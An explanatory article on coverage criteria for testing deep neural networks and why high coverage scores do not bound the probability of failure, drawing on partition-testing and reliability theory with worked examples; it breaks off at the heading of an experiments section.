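# Test coverage and the probability of failure in deep learning systems

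## What a coverage score measures and what a failure probability measures

A deep learning system is a computer program that contains at least one neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems steer cars, read medical images and detect malicious software. Engineers who test one before it goes into service can report two numbers. A coverage score is the share of a list of items, usually parts of the network, that the tests have exercised. A failure probability is the chance that the system gives a wrong output on an input it meets in use. The case for putting the system into a car or an aircraft depends on the failure probability, or on a credible upper limit to it. But since 2017 a large body of research on testing neural networks has concentrated on coverage, and the relation between the two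 numbers remains unsettled.

### Networks, test suites and oracles

A neural network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the preceding layer by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most popular activation function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network gets most of the training data right. A classifier's answer is the label whose output neuron has the largest value.

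A test suite is a finite set of inputs on which testers run the system. They also need an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output for a given input is correct. A person can act as the oracle for a few hundred photographs, but checking many more soon becomes too expensive, and some judgements are hard even for experts. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a security professional who cannot easily tell whether a file is malicious without running it. It uses several networks trained for the same task as oracles for one another. If one driving network turns left where the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. Testers can also use distance, since an image that differs only slightly from one with a known label should receive the same label. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues,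 2018) found that all the testing approaches it covered related to this property. Comparing networks misses any mistake they all share, and the distance rule cannot be applied to an input far from every labelled example.

### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Coverage began as a measure for ordinary programs. Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of the outcomes of its "if" and "switch" choices that at least one test takes. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and which avionics guidance applies to the most critical software, is stricter. Testers must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, explain it with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests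 suffice:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 are enough to give every condition, and the decision itself, both possible values. Adding tests 3 and 4 shows that each condition can change the decision on its own. Only "a > 3" changes between tests 2 and 3, only "b = 0" between tests 3 and 4, and only "c ≠ 4" between tests 1 and 4, and the decision changes each time.

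None of this carries over directly to a neural network, because the code that runs a network performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed to count neurons. Write $N$ for the set of neurons, $T$ for the test suite, $out(n,x)$ for the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ for a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is then

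$$NCov(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N : out(n,x)>t \text{ for at least one } x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

(The formula printed in the paper has a "for all" sign where the surrounding text requires "at least one".)

A toy network shows the arithmetic. Let it take two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and let it have four ReLU neurons that compute $a-b$, $b-a$, $a+b-1$ and $a+b-1.8$, with negative results set to zero. Three test inputs give these activations:

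| Input (a, b) | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0, the tests activate A, B and C but never D, so neuron coverage is 75%. At a threshold of 0.7, C no longer counts as activated, and coverage falls to 50%. Adding the input (1, 1), on which C outputs 1 and D outputs 0.2, raises coverage to 100% at a threshold of 0 and to 75% at 0.7. The calculation doesn't use the network's final answer or whether that answer was right.

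### Finer ways of counting

Neuron coverage has the same general form as statement coverage. Huang and colleagues write that form as

$$M(R,T)=\frac{|\{r\in R : \text{some test case in } T \text{ covers } r\}|}{|R|}$$

where $R$ is a list of test objectives. Different criteria put different things on the list.

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single on-off threshold with ranges. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, $low_n$ and $high_n$. The interval between them is the neuron's "major function region", and everything outside it is the "corner-case region". For k-multisection coverage they cut the interval into $k$ equal sections and count how many of them the tests reach:

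$$KMNCov(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}(\text{number of sections of } n \text{ that } T \text{ reaches})}{k\,|N|}$$

Neuron boundary coverage concerns the corner cases. If tests push $U$ neurons above their recorded maximum and $L$ neurons below their recorded minimum, the score is

$$NBCov(T)=\frac{U+L}{2\,|N|}$$

and the variant called strong neuron activation coverage keeps only the upper side, $U/|N|$. Top-k neuron coverage ranks the neurons within each layer. It is the share of neurons that were among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test:

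$$TKNCov(T,k)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{i} top_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

where $top_k(x,i)$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons of layer $i$ on input $x$.

Suppose the training data produced outputs from 0 to 1 for neurons A, B and C in the toy network, and from 0 to 0.2 for D. With $k=4$, the three original tests reach two sections for each of A, B and C and one for D. That is seven of the sixteen sections, so multisection coverage is 44%. Top-1 coverage is 75%. Boundary coverage is zero, and no test suite could raise it above 50%, because half of the boundary regions lie below the recorded minimum of 0, where a ReLU output cannot fall.

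All of these criteria treat neurons one at a time. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks by looking at pairs of features in neighbouring layers, where a feature is a neuron or a set of neurons. The feature in the deeper layer is treated as the decision, and the features feeding it are the conditions. Each test case is a pair of inputs. Under sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of features if the condition feature switches between active and inactive, no other neuron in its layer does, and the decision feature also switches. In their worked example, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair made up of the first neuron in one layer and the first neuron in the next. The sum inside the earlier neuron goes from 0.4 to −1 while the other two neurons in its layer keep their signs, and the sum inside the later neuron goes from 0.8 to −14.

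The other three members of the family replace one or both of the switches with a "value change", a shift in activation that the developer has defined as significant. In value-sign coverage, the condition feature changes in value, no neuron in its layer changes sign, and the decision feature switches. In sign-value coverage, the condition feature switches and the decision feature changes in value without switching. In value-value coverage, both features change in value and neither switches. They were added because a barely perceptible change to an image can drastically alter a network's output without any neuron in a layer turning on or off.

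Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, objected that counting neurons conveys little about any individual input, since some inputs naturally activate more neurons than others. They measure how unusual an input is compared with the training data. For each input they record the activation trace, the vector of activations across a chosen set of neurons. One version of their measure estimates the probability density $\hat f$ of traces from the training data and defines surprise as $-\log \hat f(x)$, so that rarer traces score higher. The other version is a ratio of distances, $dist_a/dist_b$. Here $dist_a$ is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace in the class that the network has predicted, and $dist_b$ is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. Surprise coverage divides the range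 from 0 to an upper limit $U$ into $n$ equal buckets:

$$SC(T)=\frac{\text{number of buckets that contain the surprise value of some } x\in T}{n}$$

"Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy" notes that surprise coverage, unlike structural coverage, has no natural finite list of targets, because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. A picture of a traffic sign would surprise an animal classifier but would be useless for testing it. Someone therefore has to choose an upper limit $U$ on the surprise values that the score covers.

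Other criteria divide the input space directly. Huang and colleagues describe one that cuts the space into small boxes and generates a test for each. They also describe one for self-driving cars that sorts scenes by conditions such as weather and landscape, and weights each combination by its relative importance. This comes closer to describing how the car will be used, but the weights reflect importance rather than how often each combination occurs. Neural Coverage, a later criterion, is based on the distribution of a layer's outputs instead of a count of active neurons.

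The choice among these definitions matters a lot in practice. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) computed many of the scores for standard test sets in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. They ran LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and ResNet20, a larger one that sorts colour photographs into ten classes, each on its usual 10,000 test images.

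| Criterion | LeNet-1 (%) | ResNet20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.81 | 13.99 |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 95.0 | 98.75 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 60.23 | 71.16 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.87 | 5.55 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 5.77 | 24.66 |
| Value-value coverage | 100.00 | 99.63 |

So the same images and the same network can yield coverage scores from under 1% to 100%, depending on the criterion and its settings. A score of "95% coverage" means very little unless both are known.

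### The failure probability

A failure probability needs two ingredients that are missing from the structural formulas above. One is a verdict from an oracle on each input. The other is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use, a notion that software engineers owe to John Musa's work on reliability. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define the failure probability of a classifier, which they write as $\lambda$, by combining the two. For a finite or countable set of possible inputs $X$ it is

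$$\lambda=\sum_{x\in X} Op(x)\,I(x)$$

where $Op(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is the next input, and $I(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it does not. For continuous inputs an integral takes the place of the sum. They call the quantity the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), and it corresponds to what safety engineers call the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

Suppose the toy network receives only four inputs in use: (1, 0) with probability 0.5, (0, 1) with probability 0.3, (0.8, 0.8) with probability 0.19 and (1, 1) with probability 0.01. If it fails only on (1, 1), its failure probability $\lambda$ is 0.01. If it fails only on (0.8, 0.8), $\lambda$ is 0.19. If the network that fails on (1, 1) is moved to a site where that input occurs 40% of the time, its failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.4, although its weights are unchanged. The three original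 tests give 75% neuron coverage in all these cases.

Test accuracy can be used to estimate a classifier's $\lambda$, but only if the test set is a fair sample from the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues point out this condition, and note that developers often deliberately collect balanced data so that the network learns every category, however rare. The ResNet20 in the table above had a test accuracy of 68.7%, so its failure probability would be about 31% per image if images in use were distributed as they are in the test set. With a different distribution, it could be higher or lower. The network's neuron coverage on the test set, with the threshold at 0, was 100%.

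### Probability, confidence and harm

The failure probability $\lambda$ is a property of a particular network in a particular use. Nobody knows it exactly for a real system, so assessors make claims about it, for instance that $\lambda$ is no greater than 0.001, with 95% confidence. Discussions of safety easily confuse confidence in such a claim with $\lambda$ itself. More testing can tighten the claim without changing $\lambda$.

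Zhao and colleagues give a simple form for such a bound when the uncertainty about $\lambda$ roughly follows a normal distribution:

$$\text{upper bound}=E[\lambda]+z\sqrt{V[\lambda]}$$

$E[\lambda]$ is the estimate, $V[\lambda]$ is its variance, and $z$ is a constant that grows with the level of confidence. Suppose the estimate is 0.002 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.001. The assessor can then state a bound of about 0.0036 with 95% confidence or about 0.0043 with 99% confidence. Both bounds come from the same evidence about the same network, so neither a bound nor its confidence level is complete without the other.

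"Confidence" has more than one technical meaning. For a classical statistician, 95% confidence means that the procedure would give a correct bound in at least 95% of repeated assessments. For a Bayesian, it is the assessor's probability that the bound holds, given the evidence and prior beliefs. Both meanings are unrelated to the "confidence" score that a classifier outputs with its answer, such as 0.98 for an image it labels a cat.

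Failures also differ in the harm they cause. If a network reads traffic lights, calling a red light green is dangerous, while calling a green light red mostly causes delay. Zhao and colleagues use this example to separate safety-critical misclassifications from those that only affect performance. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between a reliability claim, which is about the probability of failures, and a safety claim, which is about the probability of failures that matter for safety. An assessor can use the same statistics for both by redefining $I(x)$ to equal 1 for dangerous failures and 0 otherwise.

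To account for severity when comparing frequent minor failures with rare catastrophic ones, an assessor can replace $I(x)$ with $h(x)$, a measure of the damage that follows from the output on $x$. The sum $\sum Op(x)\,h(x)$ is then the expected harm per input. The damage depends on the whole system, not only the network, since a second sensor or an emergency brake may prevent an error from causing harm. Dong and colleagues therefore start from a safety target for the complete vehicle and use fault trees to derive the failure probability they can allow the network.

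### Testing to find errors and testing to measure them

Software engineers distinguished two purposes of testing long before anyone measured neuron coverage. In *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call them debug testing, in which testers look for defects to remove, and operational testing, in which they try to gain confidence that the program is reliable. Operational testing is now often called assessment testing. In practice, the two differ in how testers choose inputs. Debug methods tend to ignore random selection from an operational profile, which is essential to operational methods.

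A tester who finds 50 failures in 1,000 hand-picked inputs has 50 useful leads for repair. But the 5% failure rate can't be used to estimate $\lambda$, because the tester chose inputs that seemed likely to cause failures. If the 1,000 inputs had been an independent random sample from the operational profile, 5% would have been a reasonable estimate, even if most of the sample revealed nothing new to fix.

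Strigini and Pizza (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, classify tests chosen to satisfy a coverage criterion as debug testing and contrast them with tests chosen by their probability of occurring in use. Research on neural networks has also mostly used coverage for debugging. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a review of 89 papers, identify the field's underlying assumption that greater coverage goes with a greater likelihood of finding errors. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish how often users will run into those errors.

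Pei and colleagues, for example, wrote a program that changes an input step by step, both to activate idle neurons and to make similar networks disagree. On an ordinary laptop, it produced an average of one error-revealing input per second. In one of them, a driving network that had correctly turned left at a bend turned right, into the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker. A developer would want to know about this error, but estimating a failure probability would also require knowing how often the car meets such a bend in such light, and what share of those encounters end in the wrong turn.

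Bertolino and Strigini observe in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that testing can prove a program free of faults only if it tries every input. They also observe that the way testers get from a finite series of results to a belief about future reliability is "often arbitrary".

### The open question

The survey by Huang and colleagues lists both parts of the problem among its future challenges. On validation, they warn that coverage-based testing borrows its logic from ordinary software with no guarantee that the logic still applies. Each input to a sequential program follows one path, which a variable can determine, whereas each input to a network activates many paths at once. The network's output depends on all of them together, so a single neuron can seldom change the result. They conclude that coverage-based testing needs careful validation before anyone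 can rely on it for networks.

They also want to know how low-level evidence from verification and testing can support a high-level goal for a whole system, such as correct operation over the next 100 days with a probability of more than 99%. Suppose the system receives 1,000 independent inputs a day, fails on each with probability $\lambda$, and every failure counts. The probability that it handles all 100,000 inputs without a failure is $(1-\lambda)^{100{,}000}$. For that probability to exceed 0.99, $\lambda$ must be below about one in ten million.

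Seven years after the survey first appeared, Guo and colleagues still listed the correlation between structural coverage and the objectives of testing as an open challenge. Researchers have yet to settle whether a coverage score, alone or with other evidence, can justify any bound on $\lambda$, let alone one that small.

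## Mathematical arguments: why full coverage is compatible with frequent failure

A coverage score alone, however high, does not set an upper limit on the probability of failure. Short calculations show this for every criterion based on counting items on a list.

Besides the operational profile and the oracle's verdicts, the coverage formula leaves out how many other inputs fail along with a given one. Frankl and colleagues define a failure region as a set of failing inputs that one change to the program would fix. The region's failure rate is the probability that an input in use falls inside it. If the regions do not overlap, the failure probability $\lambda$ is the sum of their failure rates. Frankl and colleagues prefer this to counting "faults" because two programmers can correct the same wrong output with different changes that fix different sets of inputs. A test suite can exercise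 every item on a criterion's list without entering a failure region, and its coverage score is the same whether that region's failure rate is one in five or one in a million.

### Swapping the two outputs of a classifier

Suppose a classifier labels files "malicious" or "harmless" and fails with probability $p$. Swapping the weights and biases of its two output neurons gives every file the opposite label, leaving exact ties aside. Right answers become wrong and vice versa, so the failure probability goes from $p$ to $1-p$, for instance from 1% to 99%. The hidden layers don't change, so each test produces the same activations in them as before. Neuron coverage, multisection coverage, boundary coverage and top-k coverage of the hidden layers therefore stay the same, as does any other score that depends only on hidden activations.

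Any rule that converts such a score into an upper bound on $\lambda$ must give both networks the same bound, because they have the same score. To be correct for both, the bound must be at least the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is never below 0.5. With more labels, the bound must be higher still. If there are $k$ labels, an engineer can build $k$ versions of the network by shifting the labels round one place at a time. Each input gets its correct label in exactly one version, so the versions' failure probabilities average $(k-1)/k$. With ten labels, at least one version fails on 90% of inputs or more, and all ten have the same score, so the bound must be at least 0.9.

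Any tester who checked the outputs would notice the swap at once, since nearly every test would fail, but that information comes from the oracle, not the coverage score. Results from Sun and colleagues show how much coverage scores and test results can differ. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, each at least 97% accurate on validation data, and generated pairs of inputs to satisfy their four coverage criteria. They then counted the adversarial examples, which were pairs of nearly identical inputs that the network labeled differently. On the first network, the four coverage scores were between 99.7% and 100%, while between 6.7% and 21.1% of the pairs were adversarial. On the tenth, sign-sign coverage was only 86.7%, and 5.8% of the pairs were adversarial. Since a search procedure produced the pairs, these percentages are not estimates of $\lambda$ either.

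### One hundred cells, one test in each

Full coverage with every output correct is better evidence than full coverage alone. How much better depends on where the failures lie. Divide the input space into 100 cells, so that each possible input belongs to exactly one. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the next input in use falls in cell $i$, and let $\theta_i$ be the share of those inputs on which the network fails. Then

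$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{100}p_i\,\theta_i$$

A tester draws one input from each cell, at random and in line with how the cell is used, and has a perfect oracle. This covering suite exercises 100% of the cells. The probability that all its tests pass is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{100}(1-\theta_i)$$

which no longer contains the $p_i$. Another tester draws 100 inputs from the operational profile and sees no failure with probability $(1-\lambda)^{100}$.

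Suppose that the network fails on 1% of the inputs in every cell. Its failure probability is then 1% under any operational profile. The covering suite and the 100 operational tests each pass with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so dividing the space into cells does not make a failure more likely to be found.

Next, suppose that half of all inputs in use fall in one busy cell. The network fails on 20% of the inputs there and nowhere else, so $\lambda$ is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Only one test in the covering suite can fail, and it passes 80% of the time. The 100 operational tests all pass with probability $0.9^{100}$, about 0.00003. To make the covering suite equally unlikely to miss the failures, with the same number of tests in every cell, the first tester would need 48 per cell, or 4,800 in all.

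Finally, suppose the network fails only in one cell, where it always fails, and that cell receives one input in a million. The covering suite is certain to reveal the failure, while the operational tests have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. But repairing it lowers the failure probability by only one in a million.

| Where the network fails | $\lambda$ | Covering suite passes | 100 operational tests pass |
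|---|---|---|---|
| On 1% of every cell | 0.01 | 37% | 37% |
| On 20% of a cell with half of all use | 0.1 | 80% | 0.003% |
| On all of a cell used once in a million inputs | 0.000001 | never | 99.99% |

The covering suite always detects the fault in the best of the three networks, but is more likely to miss the fault in the worst network than in either of the others. If one network had both the busy cell's fault and the rare cell's, a tester using the covering suite would find and repair only the rare cell's fault four times out of five. That repair would reduce the failure probability from about 10.0001% to 10%.

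The repair could still be worth making if a failure in the rare cell would kill someone. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) criticizes testing by cells but presents it as the only way to target catastrophic failures that are too rare to turn up in time by chance. A tester can work backwards from the accident to the inputs that might cause it and make those inputs a cell.

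At 99% confidence, a passing covering suite rules out any arrangement of failures under which it would have passed less than 1% of the time. If 100 cells receive equal shares of operational inputs, the largest $\lambda$ not ruled out is $1-0.01^{1/100}$, about 4.5%, which occurs when the failures are spread evenly. Hamlet and Taylor reach a similar figure. One test in each of 100 cells, they write, gives high confidence only that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 25, whereas 99% confidence that it is below 1 in a million takes about 4.6 million failure-free operational tests.

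If one cell accounts for half of use, passing the suite cannot establish even the 4.5% figure. The network could fail on 99% of that cell, giving a failure probability of 49.5%, and still have a 1% chance of passing the suite.

### When coverage would give a bound

One test settles a whole cell only if the network is right on every input in the cell or wrong on every one. Hamlet and Taylor call such a cell homogeneous. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, base their theory on cells of this kind. If no test fails, the program is certainly correct on every input in the cells that the tests have reached. They count all inputs equally, but weighting the cells by use turns the same reasoning into a bound on the failure probability:

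$$\lambda\le 1-\sum_{i\ \text{covered}}p_i$$

This bound holds with certainty. If the suite reaches every cell, $\lambda$ is zero. The rare cell in the table is homogeneous but the busy cell is not, which is why a single test was enough to expose the rare one. Even when the cells are homogeneous, the usual coverage score doesn't give this bound. Reaching 99 of 100 cells gives a score of 99%, but $\lambda$ could be as high as 50% if the missing cell is the busy one.

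The difficulty is knowing whether the cells are homogeneous. Hamlet and Taylor show how to construct such cells in principle. Two inputs belong to the same cell if the specification requires the same output for both and the program produces the same output for both. The program is then either right on every input in a cell or wrong on every input in it, so one passing test from every non-empty cell proves the program correct. But if the program is correct, the cells where it would be wrong are empty, and testing inputs from the other cells can't show that they are empty.

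Their example is a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. A tester can try an equilateral triangle and see the right answer, but the program may still print "equilateral" for some isosceles triangles, and the tester has no way to pick an input from that group without already knowing about the error. So testers who have perfect cells have, in effect, a proof of correctness and don't need tests. If the cells are imperfect, a passing test doesn't show that the program is correct for the other inputs in the same cell.

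Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, argue that structural coverage of ordinary programs works to the extent that inputs covering the same part of the code tend to succeed or fail together. This is plausible for branches and execution paths because a programmer wrote each one to handle one kind of case. They find no obvious feature of a neural network that plays the same role, so there is not even a good approximation to such groups of inputs.

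Neuron coverage groups inputs by the neurons they activate, and these groups overlap. In the toy network introduced earlier, whose inputs $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, neuron A is active when $a>b$, neuron B when $b>a$ and neuron C when $a+b>1$. The input (1, 0.5) activates both A and C, so if both groups are homogeneous they must have the same verdict. The same holds for B and C, which are both activated by (0.5, 1). If all three groups were homogeneous, the network would therefore be right on every input with $a\ne b$ or wrong on every one. So if it is right on some of these inputs and wrong on others, at least one neuron's group must contain both successes and failures.

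The groups are also very large. The inputs (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) together activate all four neurons of the toy network, including D, which activates only when $a+b>1.8$, so these two tests give 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. Both inputs lie in a corner that makes up 2% of the input square, which leaves the other 98% untested.

### Stronger criteria and activation patterns

One possible remedy is to demand a criterion that is harder to satisfy. Sun and colleagues compare criteria with an ordering that they call "weaker than". Criterion $M_1$ is weaker than $M_2$ if, for every network $N$ and test suite $T$,

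$$M_1(N,T)<1\ \Rightarrow\ M_2(N,T)<1$$

A criterion $M_1$ is weaker than $M_2$ if any suite that scores 100% on $M_2$ also scores 100% on $M_1$. Neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage. Sign-sign coverage of a pair of neurons requires two inputs, and the deeper neuron must be active on one and inactive on the other. A suite that never activates a neuron therefore can't cover any pair in which that neuron is the deeper one. Sun and colleagues also prove that multisection and boundary coverage are weaker than sign-value coverage, provided the tester defines a "value change" suitably.

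The ordering does not carry over to failure probabilities. It compares criteria only at a score of 100%, so it does not show whether 90% on one is better than 95% on another. Even at 100%, a suite that meets the stricter criterion is not necessarily more likely to reveal a failure. Suppose a tester cuts each of the other 99 cells in the network with the busy cell into ten. Covering all 991 cells implies covering the original 100, so the new criterion is at least as strong. It takes 891 more tests, yet the suite still passes 80% of the time. If the tester had instead cut only the busy cell, into ten equally used parts, nine extra tests would have reduced the chance of passing to 11% at most. Whether a cut helps depends on how often each cell is used and where the failures are, which the ordering does not take into account.

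The strictest criterion in the comparison is safety coverage. Its cells are activation patterns, each of which lists every neuron as active or inactive. Nine patterns can occur in the toy network, and the two tests that gave 100% neuron coverage reach only two of them. An activation pattern corresponds to an execution path through an ordinary program, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The smallest of the ten digit-reading networks has 152 hidden neurons and so up to $2^{152}$ patterns, about $6\times10^{45}$. For larger networks, Sun and colleagues mention more than $2^{10{,}000}$. Some of these patterns may be impossible, as in the toy network, but a trillion tests would still reach a negligible share of any number this large. Reaching 100% is also NP-hard, so there is no known method that does it efficiently in general.

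Even a suite that reached every pattern wouldn't necessarily meet the condition for a bound. Within one pattern, each output of a ReLU network is a linear function of the input, but the label with the highest output can still change. Suppose the toy network has two labels whose scores are $a-b$ and a constant 0.5. Among the inputs that activate only neuron A, the network's answer changes where $a-b$ passes 0.5. If the correct label is the same on both sides, the network is right on one side and wrong on the other. One test per pattern is therefore not enough for the link that Sun and colleagues draw between going through all patterns and formal verification. A verifier has to check every input in each pattern, for example by solving linear constraints.

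### Partition testing against random testing

Researchers on ordinary software had a similar debate well before neuron coverage existed. In partition testing, testers divide the input space into cells and choose tests from each, while in random testing they draw all the tests from the whole space. In *Proportional sampling strategy*, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) trace the debate to two textbooks from the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest method, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests. In 1984 Duran and Ntafos simulated both methods and found, to general surprise, that partition testing was only slightly better at revealing failures.

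Hamlet and Taylor tried to find out why by running simulations. One series had 25 cells with one test in each. Most cells had a failure rate below 4.9%, and a few had a rate above 98%. When each cell had a 2% chance of having the high rate, partition testing found at least one failure with probability 0.75 and random testing with probability 0.66. They varied the number of cells, the number of tests and the failure rates, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Their simulated programs were much worse than anything a company would release, with an average failure rate of about 4% in the original setting. But a limiting case gives a similar answer for rarer failures. Suppose there are $k$ equally used cells, and every input in one of them fails while all other inputs pass. One test per cell is certain to find a failure, and $k$ random tests find one with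 probability $1-(1-1/k)^k$, which approaches 63% as $k$ grows.

Partition testing did better when Hamlet and Taylor made the failure-prone cells rarely used. In one such run, it found a failure with probability 0.71, compared with 0.48 for random testing. Making the cells more homogeneous had little effect. They concluded that the advantage comes only from sampling more heavily where failures are likely, and that this undermines most coverage methods, which ignore the likelihood of failure when dividing the input space. They suggested "suspicion testing" instead, with extra tests for routines such as those written by the least experienced programmer or changed late in the project.

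Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced simulation with algebra. Partition testing can be better than random testing, worse or equal, depending on whether the cells gather the failing inputs together and how many tests go to those cells. Weyuker and Jeng also found a condition that requires no knowledge of the failures. If all cells are the same size and receive the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to reveal a failure. Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995), in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*, report a generalisation by Chen and Yu to cells of different sizes, with tests allocated in proportion to size. The reason is the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. If cell $i$ receives $n_i$ of the $n$ tests, then

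$$\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}\ \le\ \Big(\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}(1-\theta_i)\Big)^{n}$$

The left side is the probability that all the partition tests pass. When $n_i/n$ equals the cell's share of the input space, the right side is the probability that $n$ random tests all pass.

The proof also works with each cell's share of use in place of its size, in which case the comparison is with operational testing. The covering suite did badly because it gave only 1% of its tests to the busy cell, which has 50% of the use. If the other 99 cells share the remaining use equally, a proportional suite that still reaches every cell needs 198 tests, 99 of them in the busy cell. It misses the problem with probability $0.8^{99}$, less than a third of the probability for 198 operational tests. A tester can therefore combine coverage with statistical sampling, but must first know how often each cell is used.

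Partition testing can also be justified when nobody knows where the failures are. Suppose that the failure rates of $k$ cells are independent random quantities with the same mean $\mu$. One test in each cell finds no failure with probability $(1-\mu)^k$. For $k$ operational tests, that probability is the average of $(1-\lambda)^k$ over the possible values of $\lambda$, the failure rate in operation. The mean of $\lambda$ is also $\mu$, and because the curve $(1-\lambda)^k$ bends upwards, its average cannot be lower than $(1-\mu)^k$. Under these assumptions, partition testing is at least as likely as operational testing to find a failure, and usually more likely. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also defends partition testing and rejects as incorrect some of the earlier findings that it is inefficient.

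### Delivered reliability

All of these comparisons ask how likely a tester is to find at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues thought this the wrong measure. What the user gets is the program after repair, so they compared methods by the failure probability that remains. Let failure region $i$ have failure rate $q_i$ in use, and let each debug test hit it with probability $d_i$, the detection rate. Assume that every failure leads to a perfect repair of its region. After $T$ tests the expected failure probability is

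$$\sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T\ \text{ for debug testing,}\qquad \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T\ \text{ for operational testing}$$

With only one region, debug testing does better whenever $d>q$, that is, whenever a test chosen by the tester's intuition is more likely to hit the region than an input met in use. With several regions, the result also depends on which ones the tester finds. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which tests keep exposing failures and programmers keep fixing them, but the regions are so rarely used that the program hardly improves.

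One example has a large region with a failure rate of 0.01 and five small ones with a rate of 0.001 each, so $\lambda$ starts at 0.015. The target is 0.01, which the tester can reach by finding either the large region or all five small ones. The debug tester runs one test in each of six cells, with one region per cell, and has a 1% chance of hitting the large region. The operational tester runs six tests drawn from the profile.

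| Method | Finds at least one failure | Reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Debug testing, certain to hit each small region | 100% | 100% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance of hitting each small region | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance of hitting each small region | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Debug testing, certain to hit four small regions, 1% chance for the fifth | 100% | 2.0% |

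In this example, the tester has a 50% chance of hitting each small region, while a test drawn from the operational profile hits any one of them 0.1% of the time. A tester with such remarkably good intuition almost always finds something to repair, but is less likely to reach the target than one who samples from the profile. Frankl and colleagues admit the example is somewhat contrived.

They also give an example in which debug testing does better at first. The debug tests are good at finding one large region but almost never find the 19 small ones. After 400 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The two are equal at about 1,300 tests, and after 10,000 the probability is 0.0019 with debug testing and 0.0007 with operational testing.

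The case for debug testing is strongest when a program is already very reliable. Operational tests then almost never fail, so they give developers nothing to repair, and only a deliberate search for failures could improve the program. But Frankl and colleagues point out that the search may find only failure regions that are reached too rarely in use to matter, or none at all. Even if the search succeeds, the debug tests cannot show how reliable the program has become.

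Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, apply this reasoning to neural networks. They cite a 1984 study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would each take 5,000 years of normal use to cause a failure. Most methods for finding adversarial examples ignore the operational profile, so a developer may use the whole testing budget on errors this rare. Zhao and colleagues propose searching instead for "operational" adversarial examples, which lie where the profile is dense and the network is likely to fail. Coverage criteria for networks would need a similar link to probable failures. Hamlet and Taylor had already asked for such a link from anyone who recommended a partition method, even for debugging.

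## Experiments: does higher coverage go with more errors found or a more robust network?

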